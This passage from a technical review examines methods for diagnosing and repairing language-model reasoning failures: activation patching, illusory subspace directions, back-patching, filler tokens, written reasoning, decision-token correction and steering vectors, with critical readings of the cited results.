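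Han and colleagues patched the positions where the two wordings differed, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases where rewording had flipped Llama's answer, but in only 3 cases for Mistral and none for Qwen. They conclude that the failures in Llama pass through a narrow bottleneck, while those in Mistral and Qwen spread along many redundant paths.

Qwen's failure to recover the right answer in any of the 60 problems is puzzling, though. When a name swap changes a single token, restoring that token's original activation just after the first layer undoes almost the entire edit, because the other positions have had only one layer in which to pick up the new name. The model should then behave nearly as it did on the original problem and give the right answer at least occasionally, however redundant the later processing is.

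The paper does not explain how the researchers matched positions when the wordings had different numbers of tokens, as "$5" and "5 dollars" may. Copying activations into the wrong positions could easily ruin an answer. Also, when the model writes out its working, each new token draws on the layers below the patch, which still hold the reworded prompt. Llama often recovered under the same procedure, so neither problem is obviously enough to explain Qwen's results. But I would want to see the experiment repeated on name swaps with equal token counts before concluding much about Qwen's architecture.

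### Patching only part of an activation

An activation contains thousands of numbers, most of which may have nothing to do with the failure. Researchers therefore often patch along a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and a_good and a_bad are the activations from the successful and failed runs, the patched activation is

a_bad + (v·a_good − v·a_bad) v

Changing only the activation's component along the direction v can produce the right output by a route that the model does not normally use, even though it looks like a more precise version of the same test.

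Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden units. The network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes only from the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

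Now suppose the network runs on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and we patch from a run on 3, which gives (3, 0, 3). Along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the patch adds (1, 1, 0). The hidden values become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. This is the output for 3, but the patch hasn't changed the third unit, the only one that normally carries the signal. Instead, the difference between the two runs in the first unit has activated the second.

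Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the answer is Mary. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model favour John. This patching cut the model's preference for Mary by 46.7%. But patching the layer's whole activation slightly increased that preference, and the direction's effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of it that doesn't affect the layer's output. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which was 140.7% before the same kind of removal and 127.5% after it.

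Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen in many MLP layers, but later researchers have questioned whether it is common in practice. The distinction between a real and an illusory direction is also less sharp than the toy network suggests, because rotating the network's hidden units turns the real direction into the illusory one and vice versa.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose patching the whole activation as a check, because this involves no training and transfers only what the model computed at that location. In six small models, they compared it with directions trained to push the output towards the desired answer. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, so the excess came mainly from the training objective.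 The check would not detect the misleading direction in the three-unit example, because that direction has the same effect as the whole activation. Detecting it requires removing the unit that has no influence on the output and seeing that the effect vanishes.

An unusual activation does not reliably show that a patch is misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that trigger hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether these two cases can be told apart. In four models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then switched them off to see which successful patches had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest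 natural activation was worse than guessing at identifying those patches.

Training a direction made the problem worse. When the planted pathways were of a kind that pushes individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task came mostly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. But when Liu and Chen barred the trained direction from the part of the activation that unmodified Qwen2.5-7B normally uses, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task showed such signs.

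Getting correct answers through an unusual pathway doesn't show where the original failure came from, and the pathway may behave differently on untested inputs. Someone who only wants correct answers might still accept the pathway if it worked reliably.

### From diagnosis to repair

Han and colleagues used their results to sort failures into three classes. They call failures localized if patching recovers more than half of them. If patching recovers less than 10%, they call the failures distributed if disabling attention sublayers restores more answers than disabling MLP sublayers, and entangled if disabling MLP sublayers restores more. They predicted that localized failures would be the easiest to repair.

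Two repairs were tried on all three models: adding the average-difference steering vector, computed from 100 samples, and retraining a few layers that the diagnosis had identified.

| Model | Class | Flip rate | Recovered by patching | Repaired by steering | Repaired by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Localized | 33.5% | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 25 of 222 (11.3%) |
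| Qwen2.5-7B | Entangled | 28.8% | 0 of 60 (0%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | Distributed | 45.1% | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) |

Llama was the easiest to repair, as predicted. But each class contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could be responsible, and a random guess would pick the easiest of three models to repair a third of the time. If the true rates for steering were equal in Llama and Qwen, a gap the size of Llama's lead would still appear by chance about 9% of the time. The evidence for the distinction between distributed and entangled is even weaker, since a difference of five or six problems out of 60 decided which type of sublayer was dominant.

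The ablation results don't fit well with a bottleneck in Llama. On an average problem, disabling any one of about six attention sublayers or five MLP sublayers restored the right answer. Perhaps many of Llama's flips were close calls that almost any disturbance could reverse. That would also explain why both patching and steering worked best on Llama.

### Why 71.7% became 12.2%

Patching uses activations from the run on the original problem, which the model answered correctly. That run doesn't exist in ordinary use, because a user who types "5 dollars" has not also supplied the "$5" version. If they had, the model could answer that version directly. The 71.7% therefore measures how often the right activations would fix the answer if they were available.

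Steering has to make do with an average. For problem i, the patch in effect adds the correction

δᵢ = h_original,ᵢ − h_reworded,ᵢ

while steering adds α times the mean of these corrections over the sample, and α was 0.5 for Llama. Whatever is specific to one problem tends to cancel out. If one problem needs the correction (3, 1) and another needs (−3, 1), their average is (0, 1), which leaves out the larger part of both. Patching also had the benefit of hindsight, since it counted as a success if it worked at any layer, whereas steering must settle on its layers in advance.

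If the averaged vector had captured something like "treat 5 dollars as $5", steering should have helped more with rewritten numbers than with changed names, where the replacements were random. Instead, it helped slightly less with numbers in all three models. For Llama, the repair rates were 11.7% for numbers and 13.0% for names. The vector may therefore have worked partly as a general disturbance. Steering with a random vector of the same length would have tested this, but Han and colleagues report no such control.

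Han and colleagues also tried a rank-one edit on Qwen, which adds the product of two vectors to an MLP's weight matrix to change its response to a particular input pattern. After the edit, most samples produced malformed output, and the reported recovery was −2 out of 180, or −1.1%. They take this as evidence that entangled failures are hard to fix with local edits. However, a badly executed edit would produce the same result, and they did not try a rank-one edit on Llama for comparison.

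An edit that fixes a failure doesn't confirm that the edited location caused it. Patching a model's activations along one direction can change its output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues show that this kind of patching is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, so an edit can work the same way. They offer this as an explanation for an earlier finding that rank-one edits can change a fact even in layers where the model doesn't appear to store it.

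### The missing damage rate

For steering and retraining, Han and colleagues count only the answers that changed from wrong to right. They do not report how often right answers became wrong, so the net effect on accuracy is unknown. The negative figure for the rank-one edit does not resolve this, because they do not explain how a test on failures alone could produce it.

Steering corrected 27 of Llama's answers. About 450 of the 677 pairs had not flipped, and if steering made the answers wrong for 6% of those reworded problems, it would cancel the gain. An operator who left steering on would also apply it to the original wordings, which the model had been getting right.

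The data for a better test of the diagnosis may already exist. Patching recovered 43 of Llama's 60 flips and failed on the other 17. If localized failures are easier to repair, steering should have fixed a larger share of the 43 than of the 17. Differences between architectures could not explain the result, because the comparison would involve only one model.

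## Adding or correcting intermediate reasoning steps

Unlike patching, written reasoning steps don't require activations from a successful run, because the model generates the steps itself from the unmodified question. However, the steps sometimes cause the model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right.

### Two facts in one pass

A model completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in a single pass has to find John Lennon, the bridge entity, before it can find Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues built 82,020 of these two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They removed any that a model could still answer with the song or the word "performer" missing, since a model that simply associates "Imagine" with Yoko Ono is not combining two facts. They then looked at failures that missing knowledge can't explain, where the model had completed each half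 of the question correctly when tested separately.

To see when each entity appeared, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt and has the model describe what it represents. On the questions that Llama-3-8B got right, the bridge entity first appeared at the position of the song title, at layer 8.9 on average. Information from there reached the end of the question at layer 10.2, and the answer appeared at layer 13.5. On the failures, information moved to the end of the question at layer 7.5 on average, before the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9. In 40% of the failures, Patchscopes could find the right answer at the end of the question even though the model output something else.

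The delay did not occur in Llama-2-13B or Pythia-6.9B, where the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes. The averages also exclude the many questions where Patchscopes never detected the entity.

### Back-patching

If a model finds Lennon too late, giving it more layers afterwards should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with what they call back-patching:

1. Run the question and save the activation at one position after a later layer.
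2. Run the same question again, and write the saved activation into the same position at an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that the later result goes through the middle layers a second time.
4. Repeat this for the different pairs of layers, and count the failure as repaired if any pair produces the right answer.

This repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. For Llama-3-8B, it repaired 39% at the song title and 47% at the last word.

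Step 4 is a lenient test because only one pair of layers has to work. A model with 32 layers has about 500 pairs, and if each independently had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. In Llama-2-13B, however, patches into the upper layers almost never worked, which is expected if the model needs the remaining layers to finish its computation. Luck alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but a comparison with random disturbances of the same size would be more convincing.

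The same rule explains why back-patching was scored as keeping 100% of the answers that were already right. An answer counted as kept if just one of hundreds of pairs left it intact, and copying an activation down by a single layer changes very little, so the figure doesn't measure how often back-patching damages correct answers. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical repair, because nobody knows in advance which pair to use. They expect written reasoning to work far better.

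### Other explanations for two-hop failures

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops and found that the order assumed so far, in which a model resolves one hop after another, can reverse. On four-hop questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, the final answer appeared at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject's position at layer 5.6. They propose that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, across several positions, and that attention in the deeper layers then selects among them. On this view, a model fails when it recalls the needed fact too weakly or selects the wrong one.

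Liu and colleagues found no such reversal on two-hop questions, where the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, so the original ordering still holds for the kind of question it came from. An entity that appears very early may also be an association that the model never uses. Still, "the second hop starts too late" looks doubtful as a general explanation for longer chains.

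These failures were common in their data. Llama-3-8B failed 41% of the two-hop questions for which it could answer every component, and 59% of such questions at both three and four hops. For the older GPT-J-6B, the figures were 56% for two hops, 73% for three and 81% for four.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, also describe a problem between layers, but trace it to training. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented entities and relations. The training data included every fact on its own and some of the facts combined into two-hop questions. However long it trained, the model could use a fact as the second hop of a new question only if that fact had been a second hop in training.

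They attribute this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. By layer 5, the model has found the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. A linear formula predicted the final activations from those at layer 5 almost perfectly on these questions, but did noticeably worse on two-hop ones. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity instead and have to look up something about it, which they never learned to do from single facts.

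Zhang and colleagues fixed this by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and passing the activations through twice. The facts the model used for the first hop were then available for the second, and the model generalised to all the combinations it had previously failed. This is close to building back-patching into the architecture. The result shows that this kind of mismatch can occur in an eight-layer model trained on symbols, but large pretrained models may fail for other reasons as well.

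Writing the bridge entity down should help under any of these accounts. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model only has to answer the single-hop question about his spouse, and it can use all its layers again, including the lower ones that store the fact. The name is also a more specific cue for recall. For the failures they studied, Biran and colleagues chose cases where the model had already answered this single-hop question correctly.

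### Extra computation without content

A written step holds an intermediate result, but it also gives the model more token positions at which to compute. Researchers can separate the two effects with filler tokens, which are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of 907 mostly easy competition maths problems when it had to answer immediately. It solved 51.1% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and its answer as filler. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well, and so did repeating the problem five times. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the first model to gain measurably from filler or repeats.

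When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it solved 90.6% of the same problems. The extra positions improved its score by about 6 percentage points and full reasoning by about 45, which suggests that most of the gain from reasoning comes from the content of the steps. The structure of a transformer also supports this. Filler tokens are fixed in advance, so they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. They let the model do more computation in parallel, but not a longer sequence of dependent steps.

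There is an obvious objection. The prompt told the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem", and perhaps that sentence did the work by hinting that a correct answer mattered. The gain would then be one more case of sensitivity to wording. Follow-up runs on the same problems tested this:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, with the explanation | 51.1% |
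| Filler, without the explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The tokens affected the results, but the framing had little effect. Placement may also matter, since another attempt at some of these experiments gave different results depending on whether the filler or repeats went in the system message or the user's message.

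Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what happens at the filler positions. They used two very large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 with a trillion. Both gained from filler, by very different amounts:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another to it | 54% → 72% | not reported here |
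| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Name a letter in a word the model must first recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question gave no gain, which makes sense because a position can only read from earlier ones.

As a model runs, its attention heads cache the activations that later positions will read. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two composers died. They copied the cached activations from the first problem to the second only at the positions of 100 filler dots. In the second run, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token, and the model output it in 13% of cases. On the chains of equations, the answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and the model output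 it in 6.4% of cases.

For sums of two recalled numbers, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region. Copying the other 41 positions had little effect and never swapped the answer. The filler positions therefore hold intermediate results specific to the problem, which a hint in the prompt would not explain. But most answers did not swap, so the model must also draw on the question itself or on other positions.

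Filler also turns some right answers wrong. On the two-number sums, it turned about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so roughly 6% must have gone from right to wrong. That is more than a quarter of the 21% that were right without filler. Some of the changes in both directions may be noise between runs. None of these results shows whether filler reduces flips, because the experiments measured accuracy on only one wording of each problem.

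### Whether written reasoning reduces brittleness

Romanou and colleagues tested this directly with Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using three of the most harmful word-level edits: typos, missing common words and extra spaces.

| | Original questions | Edited questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Written reasoning first | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

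Reasoning made the model more accurate on both versions, but it reduced the drop by only 0.41 points, or about 15%. The difference is statistically significant but, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, small in practice.

Across 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 right answers wrong. If the model was right about 90% of the time without reasoning, then reasoning corrected about 41% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 2% of its right ones. That correction rate is high for an intervention that uses no information about the cause of the failure, but the new errors offset more than two fifths of the corrections.

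Reasoning may do little for robustness because the steps start from the same garbled question. If the model misreads a word, it can write the misreading into its first step and carry it through the rest. Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They had GPT-5 score the reasoning for coherence and completeness, and the scores fell by about 2 points out of 100 on edited questions. Correct answers also tended to have higher-scoring reasoning. But the prompt gave GPT-5 the correct answer, so it may have marked down reasoning that led to a different one, which could explain part of the link between scores and accuracy.

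The test also excluded questions where the grading program could not extract an answer, and it covered only one model, which was already above 90%. A weaker model has more failures for reasoning to repair. But Han and colleagues' smaller models flipped often even though they had room to write out their reasoning.

### Taking over a few decision tokens

If a chain of reasoning goes wrong at only a few points, one could correct those and leave the rest to the model. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this with two models. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model, wrote the solution. Qwen3-8B, a larger model trained to reason, occasionally supplied a single token, and the small model then continued from there.

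To decide when to intervene, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. If p_b is the small model's probability for token y and p_r the larger model's, the disagreement is

s = −Σ p_b(y) log p_r(y)

summed over all tokens y. It is large when the small model favours tokens that the larger one considers unlikely. The larger model took over when s exceeded a fixed threshold and also stood out from the average of the preceding tokens.

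The small model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 13.0%. It rose to 29.1% when the larger model supplied about 4% of the tokens and to 52.4% when it supplied about 13%. The version of the small model that Qwen's developers had trained to reason scored 43.4%. Accuracy depended heavily on which tokens the larger model supplied. It was only 26.4% when the larger model supplied 25% of the tokens at random positions, and 25.7% when it supplied the same share at the start of the solution.

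Many takeovers occurred at points that set the direction of the solution. Words associated with planning made up 1.9% of the small model's tokens but 33.3% of the takeovers. In one example, the small model misread a clause about football goals and then repeated the same wrong solution endlessly. When the larger model inserted words like "Wait" and "But" at the ambiguous point, the small model reread the clause and did the arithmetic correctly. Reasoning models write such words often, so some of the disagreement is probably stylistic, but the poor results at random positions suggest that style isn't the whole explanation.

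Shen and colleagues report that the method corrected 152 of 400 problems and damaged 3. These counts match their benchmark scores if a problem counts as solved when at least one of eight attempts succeeds. On that measure, the small model solved 188 problems alone and 337 with help, so the method damaged 1.6% of the problems the model solved alone. However, a problem that fell from eight successes to one would not count as damaged. The 1.7-billion-parameter model seems to have had uncounted losses of this kind on GSM8K. With about 6% of tokens taken over, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 93% to 97%, but its accuracy per attempt fell from 75.4% to 72.0%.

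As a repair, the method also takes more compute than running the larger model alone, because both models have to process every token. The larger model scored 78.1% by itself. Shen and colleagues present the method mainly as a diagnosis. A version that uses less compute, intervening when the small model is uncertain, kept much of the benefit but still needs a stronger model with the same vocabulary.

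### Editing the reasoning by rule

Rules can replace the stronger model when experts already know which steps a good answer must contain. In *Answer Engineering*, Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) wrote rules for sudden sensorineural hearing loss, a condition that needs urgent treatment, and applied them to the reasoning of Meditron3-8B, an open medical model.

Each rule has a pattern that triggers it, a stretch of text that it may change and a set of permitted edits. The program checks the text as the model writes. When a pattern appears, the program can replace a faulty phrase, return to an earlier point and try other continuations, or insert a required statement. It picks the permitted edit to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model then continues from the edited text as if it had written that text itself.

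The test measured how often the model's answer followed the clinical protocol, both for sudden hearing loss and for a contrasting condition:

| | Sudden hearing loss | Contrasting condition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.5% | 1.6% | 28.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% | 42.0% |
| Reasoning with edits | 83.5% | 77.9% | 80.7% |

Asking for written reasoning steps improved the average but more than halved compliance in the urgent condition. Testing only one of the two conditions would have led to the wrong conclusion about written reasoning.

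The edits left 16.5% of the sudden hearing loss cases and 22.1% of the contrasting cases non-compliant. Compared with unedited reasoning, they must have repaired at least 78% of the failures on the first condition and 46% on the second, and more if they also damaged some answers. The number of damaged answers cannot be determined from these net figures. A rule could damage an answer if, for example, its pattern for a condition's name also matched a sentence that rules the condition out. The program would then insert an urgent recommendation where none belonged.

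The cases came from templates, so it was easier to write patterns that matched them. The rules did not insert the treatment the test checked for, but they could insert related statements, such as one about urgency. Real clinical notes would be a harder test, and every new protocol would need its own rules.

### Errors and costs that steps add

Each added reasoning step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step is right 98% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 10 steps is entirely right 82% of the time and a chain of 30 only 55%. Real chains do better because models catch some of their mistakes, though they also sometimes change right answers to wrong ones.

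Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often models engage in harmful overthinking. They cut each model's reasoning at every line break and made the model answer from the part written so far. They counted a question as harmful overthinking if any of these early answers was right but the final one was wrong. Qwen3 did this on 22.1% of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and on 33.3% in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

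Written reasoning still helped overall, raising Qwen3's accuracy from 37.0% to 55.8% on GPQA and from 25.0% to 58.3% on AIME. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy to 77.9% and 91.7%, but that requires knowing the right answer.

Some of the overthinking on GPQA is probably luck. Each question has four options, and four random guesses would include the right one 68% of the time, so a model that wavers between options will often land on the right answer without having worked it out. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, overthinking was more common on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what guessing would produce. Lucky guesses are also unlikely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, although a year's competition is a small sample of only 30 problems.

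An operator who doesn't know the answer could stop the model once its answer has stayed the same for a while. Averaged over several models that reason about images, this saved a lot of text but did not prevent the harm:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Right answers later lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
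| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The values in the last column rose because a model that switches to a wrong answer can later return to the right one, and stopping early sometimes prevented that return. On medical questions, too, overthinking has proved easier to detect than to correct by steering.

Reasoning steps can use many tokens. Qwen3 wrote an average of 373 steps per AIME problem, but would have averaged 30 if it had stopped at the first right answer. Long chains also make users wait, because a model generates its reasoning one token at a time. Adding filler or repeating the problem in the prompt is faster, because the model can process the prompt's tokens in parallel.

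### Choosing the kind and number of steps

When a model fails a question, a sensible first step is to ask it each part separately. If it gets every part right, the smallest repair that fits the failure is to ask it to write down the one missing intermediate result. If it gets a part wrong, longer reasoning may still recover a fact that the model encodes but could not recall directly. If that fails too, the model probably needs a document that contains the fact.

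For failures caused by typos or stray spaces, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 give little reason to expect much from reasoning, and cleaning up the input would take less compute. On some syllogisms, written reasoning does worse than steering, and an operator with access to the activations can also steer a model into writing steps. If software requires an immediate answer, repeating the problem a few times is worth trying, but only after testing it on the model being used. Qwen3 with 480 billion parameters gained a little from filler on the letter task and nothing on addition.

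The best way to choose the number of steps is to test the same questions with no steps, one named intermediate result, a short chain and unrestricted reasoning, running both the original and the changed wordings several times. Comparing the repair and damage rates at each level then shows where adding steps stops being worthwhile. A model that chooses when to reason may do nearly as well with fewer steps. In Caldarella and colleagues' tests, DualMind-VLM, which was trained to make that choice, scored 66.3% with an average of 11.2 steps, while VL-Rethinker, whose training encouraged it to reason, scored 66.6% with an average of 23.4.

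Whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra tokens depends on how good the model already is. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the original questions in Brittlebench by about 1 percentage point, or one more right answer per 98 questions. If each chain took 500 tokens, that would be about 49,000 tokens per additional right answer. On GPQA, reasoning gave Qwen3 one more right answer for about every five questions.

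## Steering activations with a fixed vector

The simplest way to change a model's processing through its activations, without changing the prompt, is to add the same vector to them on every input. When Han and colleagues did this on reworded maths problems, it repaired only 5% to 12% of the cases where rewording had flipped the answer. Two other studies, one on maths and one on code, report much larger gains. Most of the gain in the maths study seems to come from getting the model to write out its working, which a prompt could also do. The code study's gain is harder to explain that way.

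### Building and adding the vector

The usual procedure is:

1. Run the model on problems with known answers and sort the runs into successes and failures.
2. Save the activation from each run at a chosen layer and token position. The last token of the prompt is a common choice, because the model computes the first token of its answer there.
3. Average the activations from the successes, average those from the failures, and subtract the second average from the first.
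4. Try several layers and strengths on problems set aside for this purpose, and keep the best combination.
5. On new problems, multiply the vector by the strength and add it at the chosen layer while the model runs.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the successes average (2, 1) and the failures average (1, −1), the steering vector is (1, 2). Suppose a new problem produces the activation (0.8, −0.6). With a strength of 0.5, steering changes it to

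(0.8, −0.6) + 0.5 × (1, 2) = (1.3, 0.4)

The activation moved from 0.4 to 1.4 units away from the average failure, and from 2.0 to 0.9 units away from the average success. This shift changes the answer only if the later layers respond to it.

Because the shift is the same for every input, steering can also damage right answers. For example, an activation already at the average success, (2, 1), would move past it to (2.5, 2). A gate can limit this damage by steering only when a failure seems likely.

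The successes and failures can be paired, for example by matching an original problem the model solves with a reworded version it fails. The two averages then differ mainly because of the rewording. Unrelated problems are easier to collect, but the ones the model fails are probably harder, so the vector may partly point from hard problems to easy ones. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025) used strings of 75 random characters as the failures, which is an even looser contrast.

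### Setting the strength

Adding too little of a steering vector changes nothing, and adding too much may make the model produce nonsense. The right amount also differs between components, because some activations vary much more than others. Suppose one attention head's activations have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the steering vector, and another's have 5. A shift of 2 units moves the first head's activations by four standard deviations, further than almost any normal input would, but moves the second's by only 0.4, well within their usual variation.

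To make strengths comparable, researchers can shorten the vector to length 1, which gives a direction θ, and measure the standard deviation σ of the activations along it. They then add

α · σ · θ

so that α counts standard deviations. With α = 2, the first head moves by 1 unit and the second by 10.

Højer and colleagues instead scaled their vector to the typical length of the model's activations. They added it to the residual stream at the middle layer of Mistral-7B and found that accuracy on GSM8K rose when α was negative. The negative sign alone doesn't show that they pushed the model away from success, because they found the direction with principal component analysis. This method picks the line along which the differences between successes and failures vary most, but it doesn't determine which way along that line the vector should point, so both signs of α need to be tested.

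As the vector's strength varied from −3 to 3, accuracy jumped up and down between neighbouring values, so some of the gain at the best strength may be luck. A vector built from bAbI, a set of simple deduction puzzles, raised accuracy on GSM8K almost as much as one built from GSM8K itself, so the effect was probably not specific to arithmetic.

### How COMPASS chooses attention heads

*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) steers only a few attention heads. The researchers gave each model maths problems with a prompt that asked for a direct answer, and saved every head's output at the last token of the prompt. For GSM8K and for MATH, a collection of harder problems, they used 800 problems that the model got right and 800 that it got wrong. A head's correctness direction runs from its average output on the problems the model got wrong to its average output on those it got right.

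Every head has such a direction, but pushing most heads along it has little effect on the answer. To find the heads that do affect it, Dutta and colleagues looked at the first token the model writes. Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers often began with "To", as in "To find the total", while its wrong answers often began with "$", followed directly by an amount.

Let p₊(t) be the share of right answers that begin with token t, and p₋(t) the share of wrong answers that do. A head's score is

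s = Σ (p₊(t) − p₋(t)) · c(t)

summed over all tokens t, where c(t) is how much one unit of steering strength would raise the model's score for t if the head's output went straight to the model's last step. Suppose "To" opens 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while "$" opens 10% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. A head that raises "To" by 1 and lowers "$" by 0.5 gets a score of 0.4 × 1 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.6. A head that raises both by 2 gets zero, because it does not favour either opening.

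The score doesn't account for how later layers would change a head's output, so it ranks heads well only within a layer. To choose the layers, Dutta and colleagues added up the positive scores in each one. The totals were close to zero for the first two thirds of the network and rose sharply over the last four to six layers. They then compared groups of layers that each ended at the final layer, chose the group and steering strength that did best on 300 separate problems, and steered the eight highest-scoring heads in that group.

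This layer profile is weak evidence of where reasoning happens, despite the paper's subtitle, *Finding Where Reasoning Lives in Language Models*. A score that counts only the direct path to the output will favour late layers wherever the reasoning happens. A middle-layer head that works through later layers could matter a great deal and still score near zero.

On GSM8K, accuracy rose in all three models. The numbers in brackets are the average tokens per answer:

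| Model | Direct-answer prompt | With COMPASS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% (93) | 83.7% (143) | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% (68) | 89.8% (138) | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 49.4% (67) | 88.0% (140) | 96.1% |

Dutta and colleagues report an average gain of 16 percentage points on GSM8K. That is roughly the average for Llama and Qwen, but the average for all three models in the table is 23 points. On the other two benchmarks, the gains ranged from 2.8 points for Llama to 22.6 points for Qwen, both on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

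These are net changes. For Llama to gain 16.9 points on GSM8K, steering must have corrected at least 51% of the wrong answers, and more if it made any right answers wrong. The paper does not report how often each happened.

### Why probe accuracy is a poor guide

Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful, also steers individual attention heads. It selects heads by probe accuracy, which here means how well a probe predicts from a head's output whether the model will answer correctly. Dutta and colleagues ran it on the same problems, again with eight heads and the same kind of direction. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8% to 30.6%. It improved accuracy in only one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, raising Llama's score on GSM8K from 66.8% to 73.8%.

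A probe may succeed because a head's output reflects how hard the problem is. If so, shifting that output towards what the head produces on easy problems would not make the problem any easier. This fits the results of probing experiments, where the features a probe relied on mostly did not control the answer.

The size of the drop is less informative. Dutta and colleagues tried strengths from 8 to 32 and reported the best result. A strength near zero would have left Llama's accuracy at about 40.8%, so a best result of 23.6% means that every strength they tried was too high for those heads. The same strength also has different effects in different layers. They corrected for this when comparing groups of layers for COMPASS, by matching the total size of the shift, but they describe no such correction for inference-time intervention. The comparison shows that choosing heads by probe accuracy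 picks the wrong ones at these strengths, but a weaker intervention might have had little effect instead of lowering accuracy.

### Ablations and transfer

Several ablations test whether the choice of heads and direction matters. On MATH-500, with the layers and strength fixed, steering Llama's selected heads along their correctness directions gave 45.0% accuracy, compared with 40.8% without steering. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the selected heads in a random direction gave 39.7%.

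The random direction lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, or five or six problems out of 500, though Dutta and colleagues call it harmful. They also ran these controls on the combination where COMPASS helped least. Its gain there was 4.2 points, or 21 problems, so it is hard to measure how much of the gain a random intervention would reproduce. GSM8K, where Llama gained over four times as much, would have been a better test.

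In a GSM8K experiment that varied the number of heads, Llama scored 65.0% without steering, 75.1% with one head, 80.4% with two, 81.9% with four and 83.7% with eight. One head therefore provided more than half of the gain achieved with eight. Reversing the steering vector reduced accuracy to 46.8%, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

The transfer tests used the heads, directions and strengths from one benchmark on another without any adjustment:

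| Test | Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
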